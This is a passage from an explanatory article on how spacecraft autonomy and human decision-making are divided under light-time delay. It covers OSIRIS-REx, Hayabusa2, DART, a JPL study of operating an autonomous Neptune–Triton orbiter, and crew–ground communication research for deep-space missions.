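Even a lenient check removes most of the danger. Tightening it from 5% to 0.1% reduces the small remaining risk but more than doubles the chance of abandoning a safe landing. A stricter hazard map has a similar effect, since marking a wider border around each boulder also shrinks the area the spacecraft will accept. The real site was less regular than a circle and could contain hazards too small to trigger a wave-off, which added to the risk of unsafe contact whatever the threshold.

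The right setting depends on the costs. If damage would cost D and a wave-off would cost A, the spacecraft should turn back when

P(unsafe) × D > A, or P(unsafe) > A / D

A team that considered losing the spacecraft 50 times as bad as a wave-off would therefore choose a threshold of 2%. The mission instead derived its thresholds from the 1% requirement, which also reflects a judgement about how bad each outcome would be.

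The spacecraft carried enough nitrogen, the gas that stirred up the sample, for three attempts. But Getzandanner and colleagues point out that in a wave-off, thrusters firing 5 metres above Nightingale might have disturbed the ground and forced the team to move to its backup site, Osprey. Osprey had less fine material, and the team could not have attempted to sample there before January 2021.

This drawback also mattered when the team debated whether to hold a second rehearsal. The first, in April, had gone well, and the second would bring the spacecraft to about 40 metres from the surface. Some argued that the spacecraft should instead continue to the surface and rely on the automatic wave-off. Others wanted more evidence before risking the site. Project leaders chose the rehearsal and postponed the sampling from August to October.

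### Six seconds on Bennu

The spacecraft touched Bennu for about six seconds, within 1 metre of its target. Getzandanner and colleagues report that the software had estimated a 0% probability of unsafe contact, so the automatic wave-off did not trigger. Both rehearsals had ended with a planned climb away from Bennu. The flight therefore tested the prediction and the thrusters, but not the decision to turn back from a hazard.

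The prediction was even more accurate than the landing. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022) found in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* that contact came 3.5 centimetres and 1.4 seconds from where and when the software had predicted. If the planning figure of 1.27 metres had described the error correctly, a result this close would occur about once in 300 attempts. The figure probably overstated the error, as the navigation team had intended. In the simplified example, overstating the error causes needless wave-offs, as a stricter threshold does, because it makes the spacecraft keep further from the edge.

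The evidence is weaker on how accurately the spacecraft could reach a target. Under the example's assumptions, it would land within 1 metre of the target about 7% of the time, so the result may be partly due to luck.

During the descent, the spacecraft had to use a small antenna, so telemetry arrived very slowly. The telemetry confirmed the touch and the climb away, but the pictures came later. Nobody on Earth could have changed the six seconds of contact, but the team could decide afterwards whether to store the sample or try again. It had planned to measure the sample by spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended. When pictures showed fragments drifting out of the collector, the team cancelled the spin and stored the sample early to avoid losing more.

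### Hayabusa2's approval points

Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft had landed twice on another asteroid, Ryugu, the year before. Its operators approved the descent in stages and left only the last part to the spacecraft. The Japanese space agency's timetable for the first touchdown (JAXA, 2019) gives two times for each important event, 19 minutes apart, one for when it happens at the spacecraft and one for when its signal reaches Earth. For example, a burn 4,500 metres above Ryugu was due at 6:33 p.m. Japanese time on 21 February. Controllers were to begin checking it at 6:52 p.m., when its signal would reach Earth, as part of "Gate 2", one of several numbered checks.

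The final shift of controllers, labelled "Go/NoGo", was due to start at 5 a.m. on 22 February. The spacecraft would pass an altitude of 500 metres at 5:36, and Earth would see this at 5:55. According to the timetable, it would be descending at 10 to 12 centimetres a second, so it would travel 230 to 280 metres in the 38 minutes a signal took to make the round trip. A stop command sent as soon as Earth saw the spacecraft pass 500 metres would have reached it more than 200 metres above the surface.

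At 45 metres, Hayabusa2 took over and looked for a target marker, a small reflective ball it had dropped in October 2018, which it used to steer towards a clear area only 6 metres across. It needed to find only this one bright object, whose position was already known, whereas OSIRIS-REx had to recognise many natural features. Davis (2019) describes the final sequence as a series of automated checkpoints. Hayabusa2 reached 45 metres on time but touched down about 36 minutes earlier than predicted, so controllers could not have relied on their forecast to time commands for individual steps.

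The automatic safeguards had already stopped a rehearsal in September 2018. At about 600 metres, Hayabusa2's laser altimeter could not get reliable readings from Ryugu's very dark surface, so the spacecraft aborted the descent and climbed away. The team adjusted the altimeter, and in another rehearsal in October the spacecraft released the marker and hovered 12 metres above the surface. The abort caused a delay but kept the spacecraft safe without anyone on Earth having to diagnose the fault first.

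After the first touchdown succeeded, people had to decide whether a second was worth the risk. JAXA's *Approach to the 2nd touchdown* notes that Ryugu has no large, flat areas and that one success did not make the next attempt safe. Dust from the first touchdown had clouded a camera lens, and controllers feared the spacecraft might mistake a bright rock for the marker. Davis reports that they lowered the start of the final descent from 45 to 30 metres and changed the image processing. JAXA made the "Go" decision at 9:58 on 10 July, the day before the landing (Hasegawa, 2019, *Japan's asteroid probe Hayabusa2 set for final touchdown*).

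### Too fast for a delay of under a minute

NASA's DART spacecraft was much closer to Earth when it deliberately hit Dimorphos, the small moon of the asteroid Didymos, on 26 September 2022. A signal took 1.5 minutes to travel to Earth and back, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that built DART. At about 21,600 kilometres an hour, DART covered about 540 kilometres in that time, and its target was only about 150 metres wide.

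For the last four hours, software called SMART Nav guided DART. It took a picture every second, found groups of bright pixels and calculated the direction to the target. It then estimated how far DART would miss by and fired the thrusters when a correction was worthwhile, given the uncertainty, the remaining fuel and the time to impact. People watched the telemetry and compared it with their simulations but did not steer.

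People on Earth could not steer DART to impact, partly because of light delay and the spacecraft's speed, but also because they needed time to analyse a picture, calculate a correction and check the command. DART began tracking Dimorphos about 68 minutes before impact, long enough for a signal to make 45 round trips. OSIRIS-REx's navigators had eight hours for similar work. Even if DART's team had needed only 30 minutes, it could have completed just two corrections. The first would have relied on a picture in which Dimorphos was two pixels wide, so an error of one pixel would have moved the aim from its centre to its edge. Two and a half minutes before impact, Dimorphos was 38 pixels wide and much easier to locate, but people no longer had time to act on the picture.

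### Decision deadline against response time

People on Earth can make a decision only if

D > 2L + T + W

where D is the time between the moment the spacecraft obtains the necessary information and the last moment when acting on it would help. The right-hand side is Earth's response time, made up of the round trip, thinking time and any wait for contact.

| Decision | Time available (D) | Shortest round trip (2L) | Who decides |
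|---|---|---|---|
| Hayabusa2: begin the descent from 20 km | Hours | 38 minutes | People |
| Hayabusa2: continue from 500 m to 45 m | About an hour | 38 minutes | People |
| OSIRIS-REx: touch Bennu or climb away | Under a minute | 37 minutes | Spacecraft |
| DART: correct its aim in the last 2.5 minutes | At most 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Spacecraft |

Distance is only one factor in whether people on Earth can intervene. They could still stop Hayabusa2 from 300 million kilometres away or more, while DART had to steer itself at about 11 million kilometres. Hayabusa2's final descent also had to be automatic, although its distance from Earth had hardly changed since the last human approval.

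Mission planners can sometimes make D longer by having the spacecraft wait, which DART could not do on its way to Dimorphos. Before its first touchdown, Hayabusa2 was not where controllers had expected, so it waited 20 kilometres from Ryugu while they spent five hours calculating and checking a new descent. It then came down faster to arrive at nearly the planned time.

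## A study of operating an autonomous spacecraft at Neptune

In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022) designed a way for people to instruct an autonomous spacecraft and find out afterwards what it had done and why. The researchers, most of them at JPL, invented a mission for the purpose. The spacecraft would orbit Neptune, fly close to its largest moon, Triton, several times, and carry two cameras, a spectrometer and an instrument for measuring plasma and particles. During a flyby, it could not hold its position and wait for Earth, as Hayabusa2 did above Ryugu. It would also face more choices than OSIRIS-REx, which only had to touch Bennu or climb away, because something worth observing could appear at any point.

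### Why daily instructions would not be enough

A picture from Neptune takes about 4 hours 10 minutes to reach Earth, and a reply takes just as long. Suppose the spacecraft photographs a plume, a jet of gas and dust rising from Triton's surface, two hours before the plume passes out of view. Even a reply sent immediately would arrive more than six hours too late.

With the same transmitter and antennas, a spacecraft at Neptune could also send data only about 1/400 as fast as one at Mars. Neptune is on average about 20 times as far from Earth as Mars is, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance.

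Operators of distant missions without onboard planning have decided nearly everything early. The team for Cassini, which orbited Saturn, planned the path 10 years before the main mission and drafted the commands two years before it (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*). The last round of updates began about 20 weeks before the commands ran. This works well for observing a crater, but a plume may start after the commands leave Earth or stop before the spacecraft arrives.

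### Three classes of observation campaign

The study describes three classes of campaign in which onboard decisions would help.

| Campaign | Example | What the software may change |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measure Neptune's magnetic surroundings over long periods | Keep full detail when activity is high and a summary when it is low |
| Mapping, with opportunistic observations | Photograph Triton's surface while looking for plumes | Interrupt the map to observe a plume |
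| Chosen targets, with opportunistic observations | Photograph a ranked list of places on Triton | Skip lower-ranked places if a camera fault costs time |

Within these classes, the researchers wrote eight scenarios, three of which include a fault. In the plume scenario, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume. The software changes the plan to observe the plume with both cameras and the spectrometer, then rearranges the rest of the mapping to lose as little coverage as possible. It can make this trade-off alone because people have already decided that a plume matters more than a complete map.

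### Stating goals and ranking them

People would make such decisions in a planning cycle before each flyby or group of flybys. For the plume, scientists would enter two linked goals: watch a certain place on Triton, and make further observations if a plume appears there. They would also enter:

- how to measure progress (if the campaign needs ten plumes, each one counts for 10%)
- what might vary, such as the number of active plumes, the length of an activity or the chance of a camera fault
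- how the goals relate to each other, including their priorities and any conditions

Castano and colleagues note that the relationships between goals currently emerge in team discussions and are not written down. Their design therefore depends on scientists being able to state their intent in advance. Chan and colleagues and the Perseverance engineers dispute that scientists can do this.

The ground software combines all the goals into a file called a task network, which operators send to the spacecraft. Each task has a priority, conditions that must hold before it can run, and expected effects on resources such as battery charge and storage. Onboard planning software called MEXEC turns the file into a schedule, which it revises when conditions change.

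The team deliberately puts more goals in the file than the spacecraft can achieve. Scientists and engineers rank the observations instead of cutting some until the rest fit, and the spacecraft works down the list. If the plume has stopped, the spacecraft uses the time set aside for it on the next goal.

### From a quick check to thousands of simulations

When a scientist adds a goal, a copy of MEXEC on the ground schedules the most likely version of the flyby. It shows at once whether the goal breaks a limit and how it affects progress on the campaigns. Once the team accepts this rough result, it predicts outcomes with Monte Carlo simulations. Each run draws a random value for each uncertain factor, such as whether the plume is still active, and simulates the spacecraft, its surroundings and MEXEC through the whole flyby.

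Each run covers many hours of flight, so the software shares the work among many computers. It then groups runs with similar results so that people can compare a few typical outcomes instead of thousands of schedules.

A hypothetical flyby shows what the team would learn. It has three goals, in order of priority: photograph a known plume, photograph a new plume if it is still active, and map the last strip of Triton's surface. The spacecraft has time for two, or only one if the camera resets. The team estimates a 30% chance that the new plume is still active and a 10% chance that the camera resets.

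| What happens | What the spacecraft completes | Expected runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New plume inactive, no reset | Known plume and map strip | 6,300 |
| New plume active, no reset | Known plume and new plume | 2,700 |
| Camera resets | Known plume only | 1,000 |

Adding the new plume to the list reduces the map strip's chance of success from 90% to 63%. The team might accept the lower chance, rank the strip higher, or shorten the plume observation until all three goals fit on a flyby without a reset. After each change, the team runs the simulations again.

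The results depend heavily on the team's estimates. If the new plume actually has a 60% chance of being active, the map strip's chance is only 36%, and running more simulations with the wrong estimate would not reveal this. The researchers adapted their method from work that simulated many possible sols for Copilot, Perseverance's ground scheduler. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that Perseverance's team eventually chose to check only the most likely sol before each uplink. But a flyby spacecraft has fewer chances to repeat a missed observation, so the less likely outcomes matter more.

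### Reconstructing a plan that changed in flight

Engineers can compare telemetry from an ordinary command sequence with a single prediction, but very different results from the Triton flyby could all be consistent with what the team wanted. Operators have to find out which tasks ran, what condition the spacecraft is in, and why MEXEC chose those tasks.

Event records, short messages that the onboard software logs as things happen, show when tasks started and ended. Sensor readings show values such as battery charge, but both kinds of data compete with science for the downlink, so there will be gaps. In later work the researchers filled these gaps with a Kalman filter, the method OSIRIS-REx used to estimate its position. For a forecast m and a reading z, with uncertainties σ_m and σ_z, the calculation is:

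estimate = (m / σ_m² + z / σ_z²) / (1 / σ_m² + 1 / σ_z²)

Suppose the battery should be at 60%, give or take 4 points, after the reconstructed tasks, and a sensor reads 55%, give or take 2. The filter combines these into an estimate of 56%, with an uncertainty of about 1.8 points. Until the next reading arrives, it projects the battery level forward using MEXEC's model of how each task uses energy, and the uncertainty grows. Planners need this estimate as the starting point for the next flyby.

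To explain a spacecraft's decision, operators must relate it to the goals they sent, the spacecraft's condition and what its software detected. In an example from JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022), operators ask for more than 15 hours of magnetic measurements, plus five observations at set Sun angles if the spacecraft detects plumes. The spacecraft skips further plume observations and takes more magnetic measurements because its image storage has reached its limit. Without the storage reading, operators might conclude that the plumes had stopped.

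By 2023 the group had designed a display that lists a task's priority, the order in which MEXEC scheduled the tasks, and the times that each kind of limit leaves open. CrossCheck gives Perseverance's planners similar information before the uplink, and JPL says the project builds on Perseverance's tools. The researchers also found that different staff ask "why" about different things, according to JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023). For example, a scientist may want to know why one plume was chosen over another, while a power engineer wants to know why the battery is low.

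### When a recovery hides a fault

In their 2023 paper, Castano and colleagues warn that onboard planning can hide a weak component by working around it. With a fixed sequence, a failing battery might prevent an observation, and operators on the ground would notice the missing pictures. MEXEC would instead drop the lowest-ranked goals, which the team expected to lose on many flybys anyway. Giving the planner more goals than it is likely to complete makes good use of spare time, but it also makes a missing observation less useful as a warning.

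Suppose the camera resets on three flybys in a row. Each time, the software restarts it and completes the most important observation, so the main results look normal. But if the chance of a reset on each flyby were really 10%, three in a row would happen only about once in 1,000. The camera has probably become less reliable, and operators who check only whether the top goals succeeded could miss the change.

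The researchers propose finding such faults by comparing telemetry with only those simulations in which the spacecraft carried out the same tasks. If the battery ends up with less charge than in nearly all of them, the choice of tasks does not explain the difference.

A report that the software found no plume is harder to interpret, because there may have been none or someone may have set the detection threshold too high. The spacecraft cannot send every picture for people to check, so the researchers built software that compares the possible explanations. It uses a network called a factor graph to link unknown quantities, such as whether a plume exists, to the measurements they affect. It then searches for the combination of values for these unknowns that best explains the data.

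The principle can be shown with a simpler calculation. Suppose a plume is active on 40% of flybys. A working detector finds 90% of active plumes, and one with the wrong threshold finds 10%. The chance of "no plume" on one flyby is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 for the working detector and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 for the faulty one, or 1.5 times as high. After n flybys without a detection,

odds of a wrong threshold = initial odds × 1.5^n

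If the initial chance of a wrong threshold is 5%, it rises to only 7% after one flyby, but to 29% after five and 75% after ten. This assumes that the flybys are independent and that the detector never reports a plume that is not there. A mission with only a few flybys might never collect enough evidence to determine whether the threshold is wrong.

### From "nominal" to "in family"

Engineers call a spacecraft's behaviour "nominal" when it matches the plan. JPL reports that with onboard planning, the team instead checks whether the behaviour is "in family", meaning similar to outcomes already seen in simulations. Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano score this similarity in a 2024 paper that shares its main title, *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, with the original study.

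Their method first stretches or compresses the two timelines to line them up, so that a small delay does not make every later task look wrong. It then calculates one score for when tasks ran and another for resources and other spacecraft readings. For tasks, the basic measure is the time two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If a task was simulated from 10:00 to 10:30 and carried out from 10:10 to 10:40, the intervals share 20 minutes out of 40, which gives 0.5. The researchers use an extended version that also accounts for the gap between intervals that do not overlap. A weighted sum of the two scores measures how closely the flight resembles each simulation.

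Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the method on simulated Neptune flybys by treating one simulation as the real flight and comparing it with the others. The method could quantify the similarity, but the "flight" and the predictions came from the same simulator, so the test gives little evidence of what would happen if the simulator were wrong about Triton or the spacecraft. The researchers state that they assume the simulations adequately represent what could happen. The method could make a harmless event look like a fault because nobody had simulated it, or make a fault look familiar because the team had simulated it often.

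The study's event log records whether a task was completed separately from whether it achieved its purpose. If vibration blurs all three pictures a spacecraft takes, the task counts as a success because every command worked, but the overall result counts as a failure because the pictures are useless.

### The autonomy engineer

Conventional teams have specialists for power, temperature and instruments, but often nobody responsible for how the onboard planner behaves as a whole. Castano and colleagues propose an autonomy engineer for this job. Before the uplink, the engineer oversees merging everyone's goals into one task network. After the downlink, the engineer works out why MEXEC made its choices and explains them to colleagues used to fixed sequences.

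The group's later work recommends including this role in both uplink and downlink. The specialist needs to know both what the team intended and what the spacecraft did to judge whether it followed that intent and to reliably recognise unusual decisions. On Perseverance, the Onboard Planner Chair did a similar job for about six months, until other engineers took it over. A Neptune mission might need the specialist for longer, because flybys would give the rest of the team far less practice than a rover's daily plans.

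### Six people, one plume and a camera reset

The researchers tried out their design with six people over three days. Four worked on JPL missions, as an instrument scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, another scientist and the autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario.

On the first day, the participants learned that the latest downlink showed an unexpected plume. They had to fit it into an existing plan so that the spacecraft would photograph it only if it was still active. The second day was for detailed predictions and the uplink, and the third for the downlink. The spacecraft had found and photographed the plume, but the researchers had added a camera reset, and the spacecraft had photographed only the less important of the features in the original plan.

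The participants generally completed their tasks, and several problems emerged:

- **A promising outcome appeared too late.** The early forecast suggested that the spacecraft could not make all three plume observations the scientists wanted. The detailed simulations later gave this a 2% chance. One scientist objected that a team might have spent a month arguing over which observation to give up.
- **A likely observation felt like a loss.** Adding the new plume reduced another observation's chance from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist behind that observation felt it had been compromised, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy.
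- **Some probabilities seemed arbitrary.** Scientists pointed out that the models described places about which people know very little.
- **The displays did not match people's needs.** Some screens lacked details the participants wanted. They worked mostly with timelines and paid little attention to the diagram of the task network.

Switching between a summary of all outcomes and a single schedule worked better and helped participants see when a plan was running out of time or power. For downlink, a spacecraft engineer suggested that comparing clusters could indicate, before the full data arrived, what the planner had chosen.

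The discussion also shifted from which observations to include to how to rank them. "We're never really sure what's in and out," the autonomy engineer said. Scientists still competed, because each change in the ranking visibly lowered the chances of somebody's observation being made.

The researchers collected recordings and written answers and looked for common themes in them. They did not report how often participants misread a display or how long they took to find the reset, and nobody planned the same flyby with a command sequence for comparison. One aim was to learn whether operators would trust the spacecraft after it behaved unexpectedly, but the published results contain no measure of trust. The results are useful for finding flaws in the design, but they are weak evidence that a real team could use it to run the mission.

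In a second, more demanding exercise in 2022, eight JPL scientists and operators handled the downlinks from two simulated Triton flybys, with competing goals, conflicting instruments and several faults. JPL reports that the tools supported the work and helped users gain trust. The summary does not include the number of faults the participants found, so it is unclear how much of that trust was justified.

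### What existed beyond the mock-ups

During the first user study, the screens were clickable mock-ups, and a member of the research team had to operate them. Some of the software meant to supply data to the screens already worked.

| Part | In the first study | By 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Working, with some modules missing | Used in further simulated flybys |
| Outcome prediction | Simulation engine built, displays mocked up | Software for exploring and clustering outcomes |
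| Goal entry | Mocked up | Working web tool for writing task networks |
| State estimation | Factor-graph software built, not yet connected to the displays | Kalman filter also built |
| Plan reconstruction | Mocked up | Interactive prototype in testing |

The goal-entry tool came closest to use on a real mission. JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) reports that planners used it for CADRE, a NASA project to explore the Moon with a group of small rovers. The developers say the tool greatly reduced modelling time and let people without planning expertise contribute, but they give no figures. They advise mission teams not to underestimate the work of modelling intent, to train staff early, and to let operators send ordinary command sequences alongside high-level goals.

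JPL listed only planned uses for the downlink tools: with CADRE, which was then due to go to the Moon in 2024; in a field campaign with a snake-like robot called EELS; and with an autonomy testbed. The 2024 work by Bhamidipati and colleagues still used simulated flybys. MEXEC has run on ASTERIA, a small satellite in Earth orbit, where operators did not have to wait eight hours for a reply.

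## Crewed missions: ground, crew and onboard software under delay

Astronauts aboard a spacecraft can approve or stop an action, shut a valve or overrule a computer without waiting for a signal from Earth. But most of the people who know the spacecraft's systems in depth stay on the ground. Parisi and colleagues write that more than 80 ground staff support the International Space Station during daytime operations, and its crew can reach them almost instantly. A crew near Mars would often have to act before hearing from such experts.

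### What moves aboard as the delay grows

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) examines incidents from Apollo and the International Space Station to see which of the ground team's jobs would have failed under a longer delay. Its delay thresholds are rough because no crew at the time had flown with a round-trip delay of more than about three seconds.

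| Round-trip delay | What the crew would have to take over |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Piloting and other direct control |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching some of its own mistakes as it works |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes or more | Running the spacecraft from hour to hour and responding to unexpected faults |

At the end of an Apollo 16 moonwalk, controllers in Houston saw loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his colleague to secure them before they snagged. A little later, they stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. With a delay of six seconds each way, a correction would reach the crew at least 12 seconds after the action that prompted it, and the dust might already be inside.

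Longer delays would shift much more work to the crew. In 2013 a pump in one of the Station's two cooling loops shut down, setting off about 30 alarms. One flight controller immediately began restarting the loop while others worked out which systems to switch off before they overheated. Half an hour later, the team realised the loop was still too cold and began testing a valve. The investigation and repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and a spacewalk to replace the pump.

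If the same pump failed 20 light-minutes from Earth, the first advice could not arrive for 40 minutes. By then, a crew of four would have had to restart the loop, choose which systems to switch off, and recognize that the restart had not solved the problem. Parisi and colleagues assign two astronauts to the restart, one to carry out the steps and one to check them, and the other two to the systems at risk of overheating. Earth could still help with analysis and planning over the following days. This replay is only a written scenario, and its designers want researchers to simulate it with a crew.

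### An exchange in which messages cross

In this invented example, a spacecraft is five light-minutes from Earth, and one of its cooling pumps is getting hot. If the temperature reaches a limit agreed beforehand, the crew may switch to the other pump without asking Earth.

| Time | On the spacecraft | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The crew reports that pump A is hot and asks whether to change to pump B | |
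| 10:01 | | Controllers, who have not heard about the pump, answer an earlier question about an air filter: "Go ahead with the change" |
| 10:05 | | The question about the pump arrives |
| 10:06 | The answer about the filter arrives | |
| 10:08 | Pump A reaches the limit, so the crew switches to pump B and reports this | |
| 10:09 | | Controllers advise against pump B because they have doubts about one of its valves |
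| 10:13 | | The report of the switch arrives |
| 10:14 | The advice against pump B arrives | Controllers tell the crew to stay on pump B and watch the valve |
| 10:15 | The crew asks whether to switch back | |
| 10:19 | The instruction to stay on pump B arrives | |
| 10:20 | | The question about switching back arrives, already answered |

At 10:06 the crew could easily mistake the answer about the filter for permission to change pumps. The clock rules this out, because with a one-way light time L,

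earliest reply = time sent + 2L = 10:00 + 10 minutes = 10:10

The advice that arrives at 10:14 is harder to deal with. Controllers sent it at 10:09, so it was based on data that left the spacecraft no later than 10:04, four minutes before the switch. They did not know about the switch, and if the crew followed their advice by switching back, the spacecraft would again be relying on an overheating pump.

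Controllers could have prevented this by covering both cases: "If you are still on pump A, reduce its load. If you have switched, stay on pump B and watch the valve." Such a message stays useful even if the situation changes before it arrives.

### Tests with astronauts and flight controllers

In May and June 2012, NASA tested how crews and flight controllers worked together under delay. *Autonomous Mission Operations* (Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues) describes a mock-up of a deep-space habitat in Houston, where crews of four had two hours to complete 12 activities with support from eight flight controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay* (Rader, Reagan and colleagues) reports that an astronaut commanded each of the four crews, and flight controllers or trainers filled the other three places. Some runs went smoothly, while others included equipment failures, such as a broken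 power converter, or a medical emergency, such as a kidney stone.

The main comparison used ten combinations of crew, scenario and delay, half at 50 seconds each way and half at 300. Crews went through each combination twice. The first time, they had tools like those on the Station: voice, procedures in static documents, and simple alarms. The second time, they also had:

- text messaging
- electronic procedures that marked the step the crew had reached
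- a live copy of those procedures for the ground, subject to the delay
- software that diagnosed faults in the power system and recommended a procedure

Crews completed about one activity fewer at the longer delay, and the new tools made little difference to that. The delay affected perceived workload more clearly. On a ten-point scale, where ratings above 3 mean the workload needs reducing, the crews' average rose from 3.25 at 50 seconds to 4.1 at 300 seconds with the old tools but did not rise with the new ones. Both crews and controllers found coordination harder at the longer delay and easier with the new tools.

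The old tools required crews to remember too much. While waiting for an answer, they began other tasks and lost their place in the first. One crew member had to write down everything he or she sent, because a request to repeat it might come minutes later. Text solved this by giving both sides a record to reread.

The tools also meant that ground approval could come after the crew had acted. One participant said the diagnosis software had recommended a procedure "which the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure". Controllers spoke less, but their workload did not always fall. Some found their work easier because they could follow the crew's progress on a screen, while others complained that they had to monitor two text windows as well as the voice channels.

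These results do not show which tool helped, because crews received all of them together. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since every crew used the new tools second, on combinations it had already seen. The effect on completed activities was small but would probably be larger in a real emergency. Participants rated the realism at 3.1 out of 5, and Frank and colleagues suggest that people had enough spare capacity to finish their work by trying harder.

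### Routine work survives, emergencies do not

Other tests found that crews could do planned work under delay. In 2010 a crew on a NASA mission in an undersea habitat off Florida carried out more than 340 exploration tasks, both with normal contact and with a 20-minute delay and contact only twice a day. Rader and colleagues report little difference between the two conditions in how many tasks the crew finished or how long the tasks took. On a later undersea mission, a crew managed all its normal activities with a 50-second delay. But when the organisers simulated two emergencies, with delays of 5 and 10 minutes, communication between the crew and the ground broke down significantly.

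*Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* analysed about half a year of voice traffic for Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. It found that 36% of the procedures studied required a conversation with the ground, and that better written procedures, better onboard systems or less interdependence could remove nearly all of these conversations. People can write down in advance what a crew will need for a planned activity, but most of the talk the paper classes as crucial concerned faults and changes of plan, for which nobody could have prepared the full text.

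Delay can be unpleasant for crews even when the work gets done. In a study on the Station, published by Kintz and colleagues in 2016, astronauts did some tasks with a 50-second communication delay and others without. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*, report that participants rated crew well-being and communication quality significantly lower on the delayed tasks, and that the delay was associated with stress and frustration. The study avoids the main weakness of mock-ups because it involved a working crew on a real spacecraft, but it relied on self-reports from participants who almost certainly knew which tasks were delayed.

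Astronauts in the Station study suggested more independence for crews and fewer exchanges. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) quotes one who expected to fly to Mars in "a spaceship that is more autonomous than the ISS". Others asked for a recording tool and for text or video messages.

### Writing messages for a ten-minute round trip

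Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied how people can communicate better under delay. In their early experiments, students in neighbouring rooms played an astronaut and an engineer dealing with a failed life-support system. The students also had to sort "asteroid samples" and record readings every five minutes. Each team did one 90-minute simulation without a delay and another with a five-minute delay each way.

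Participants often sent a second message before the answer to the first had arrived, then could not tell which message the answer was for. Many also forgot when they had sent a message. According to San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges*, after about six minutes they began to think the message had been lost and sent it again, although no reply could have arrived in under ten minutes.

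The remedies resemble parts of spacecraft file-transfer protocols, but people have to carry them out while doing other work. The table shows them applied to the hypothetical pump failure.

| Practice | What the crew would do |
|---|---|
| State the topic | Head every message about the pump "Cooling pump A" |
| State the time | Write "Sent 10:00, earliest reply 10:10" |
| Bundle information | Send the temperature, its rate of rise, the limit, and what the crew will do when the pump reaches it |
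| Repeat back | Begin the answer to an instruction by restating it |
| Use text beside voice | Put numbers and steps in text, and use voice for urgent calls |
| Set a timer | Let the message software count down to 10:10 before anyone considers sending again |

Confirming instructions by repeating them back takes longer as the delay grows. During the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970, the crew repeated instructions for starting up the lunar module, and Houston confirmed each one within seconds. Controllers believed that the main spacecraft had only 18 minutes of power left. If signals had taken five minutes each way, the crew would have received the instructions after 5 minutes, and Houston would have heard them repeated after 10. A correction would have reached the crew after 15, leaving three minutes for the work. Under a long delay, a crew can repeat the instructions and immediately begin the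 steps it can undo, waiting for confirmation only before a step it cannot undo.

Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, tested their message rules as a set. In the laboratory, 24 teams of three worked on simulated life-support failures, communicating by voice or text. Only some teams were given the rules and trained to use them. The rules helped teams keep a shared understanding and made them less likely to split related information between messages, but did not reduce the number of miscommunications.

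The rules also did well in NASA's simulated space missions in undersea and ground habitats. Karasinski and colleagues report that trained crews rated their communication with mission control about as effective on days with a delay as on days without one, whereas untrained crews rated it considerably lower. But people who misunderstand a message usually don't know it, so such ratings can miss the errors that the rules failed to reduce in the laboratory. Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023) quotes a participant in an undersea mission whose crew and controllers had mistaken answers to one question for answers to another: "you could only see it when you took the time to really analyze it".

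The evidence for text is somewhat more specific. In an earlier laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took longer to repair failures under delay, mainly when they communicated by voice. Teams without a delay seemed more prone to incorrect repairs, which hints that delay may have a benefit. None of these results separates the effects of topic labels, timers and repeating back from one another.

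### How far can a conversation stretch?

When the delay is long enough, a conversation turns into an exchange of recorded messages. The European Space Agency (ESA) paid Braided Communications, a British company, to look for the delay at which this happens. Pairs of volunteers, mostly aerospace medicine students, solved fictional emergencies by voice for 20 minutes at a time, with one-way delays of 3 to 25 seconds. They then rated how natural, clear and efficient the conversation felt.

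Ratings generally fell as the delay grew. When the researchers left out one unusually positive pair, ratings were also lower at the shortest delays than at medium ones. Several participants said that with a delay of only a few seconds, they slipped into normal conversation and talked over each other, whereas a longer delay made them wait. Only six pairs completed the experiment, so this pattern could easily be due to chance. But something similar happened with delays of minutes in a field simulation of Mars exploration. The scientists supporting the explorers made more "frantic" decisions at five minutes each way than at a longer delay, when they knew they had little chance of influencing events.

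The ESA project also tested Space Braiding, the company's own software for typed conversations under long delays. With a delay of five minutes each way, a therapist who asks a question in an ordinary exchange waits about 12 minutes for the answer: five for the question to arrive, two for the patient to type, and five for the reply to return. An hour allows five such exchanges, and the participants spend about 80% of it waiting. Space Braiding keeps both people occupied throughout, which at that delay requires several exchanges to be under way at once, so that each person can write about one while the answers to others are travelling.

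Six experienced therapists tried it in pairs, taking turns as therapist and patient in one-hour role-plays. The company concluded that therapists could deliver psychological therapy this way, but its evidence supports only the claim that trained people found such sessions workable. The study had no comparison group using ordinary delayed messages, because the researchers thought these unsuitable for therapy, and nobody playing a patient was an astronaut in distress.

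### Was it the delay or the independence?

Longer simulations can show how people cope over months, but they often change several conditions at once. Mars-500, a Russian-led programme in Moscow, shut volunteers in connected chambers for simulated voyages to Mars. In a 105-day simulation in 2009, the crew first worked under close direction, then with a 20-minute delay and much more freedom to plan its own work. Crew members reported better moods and more self-direction in the second period.

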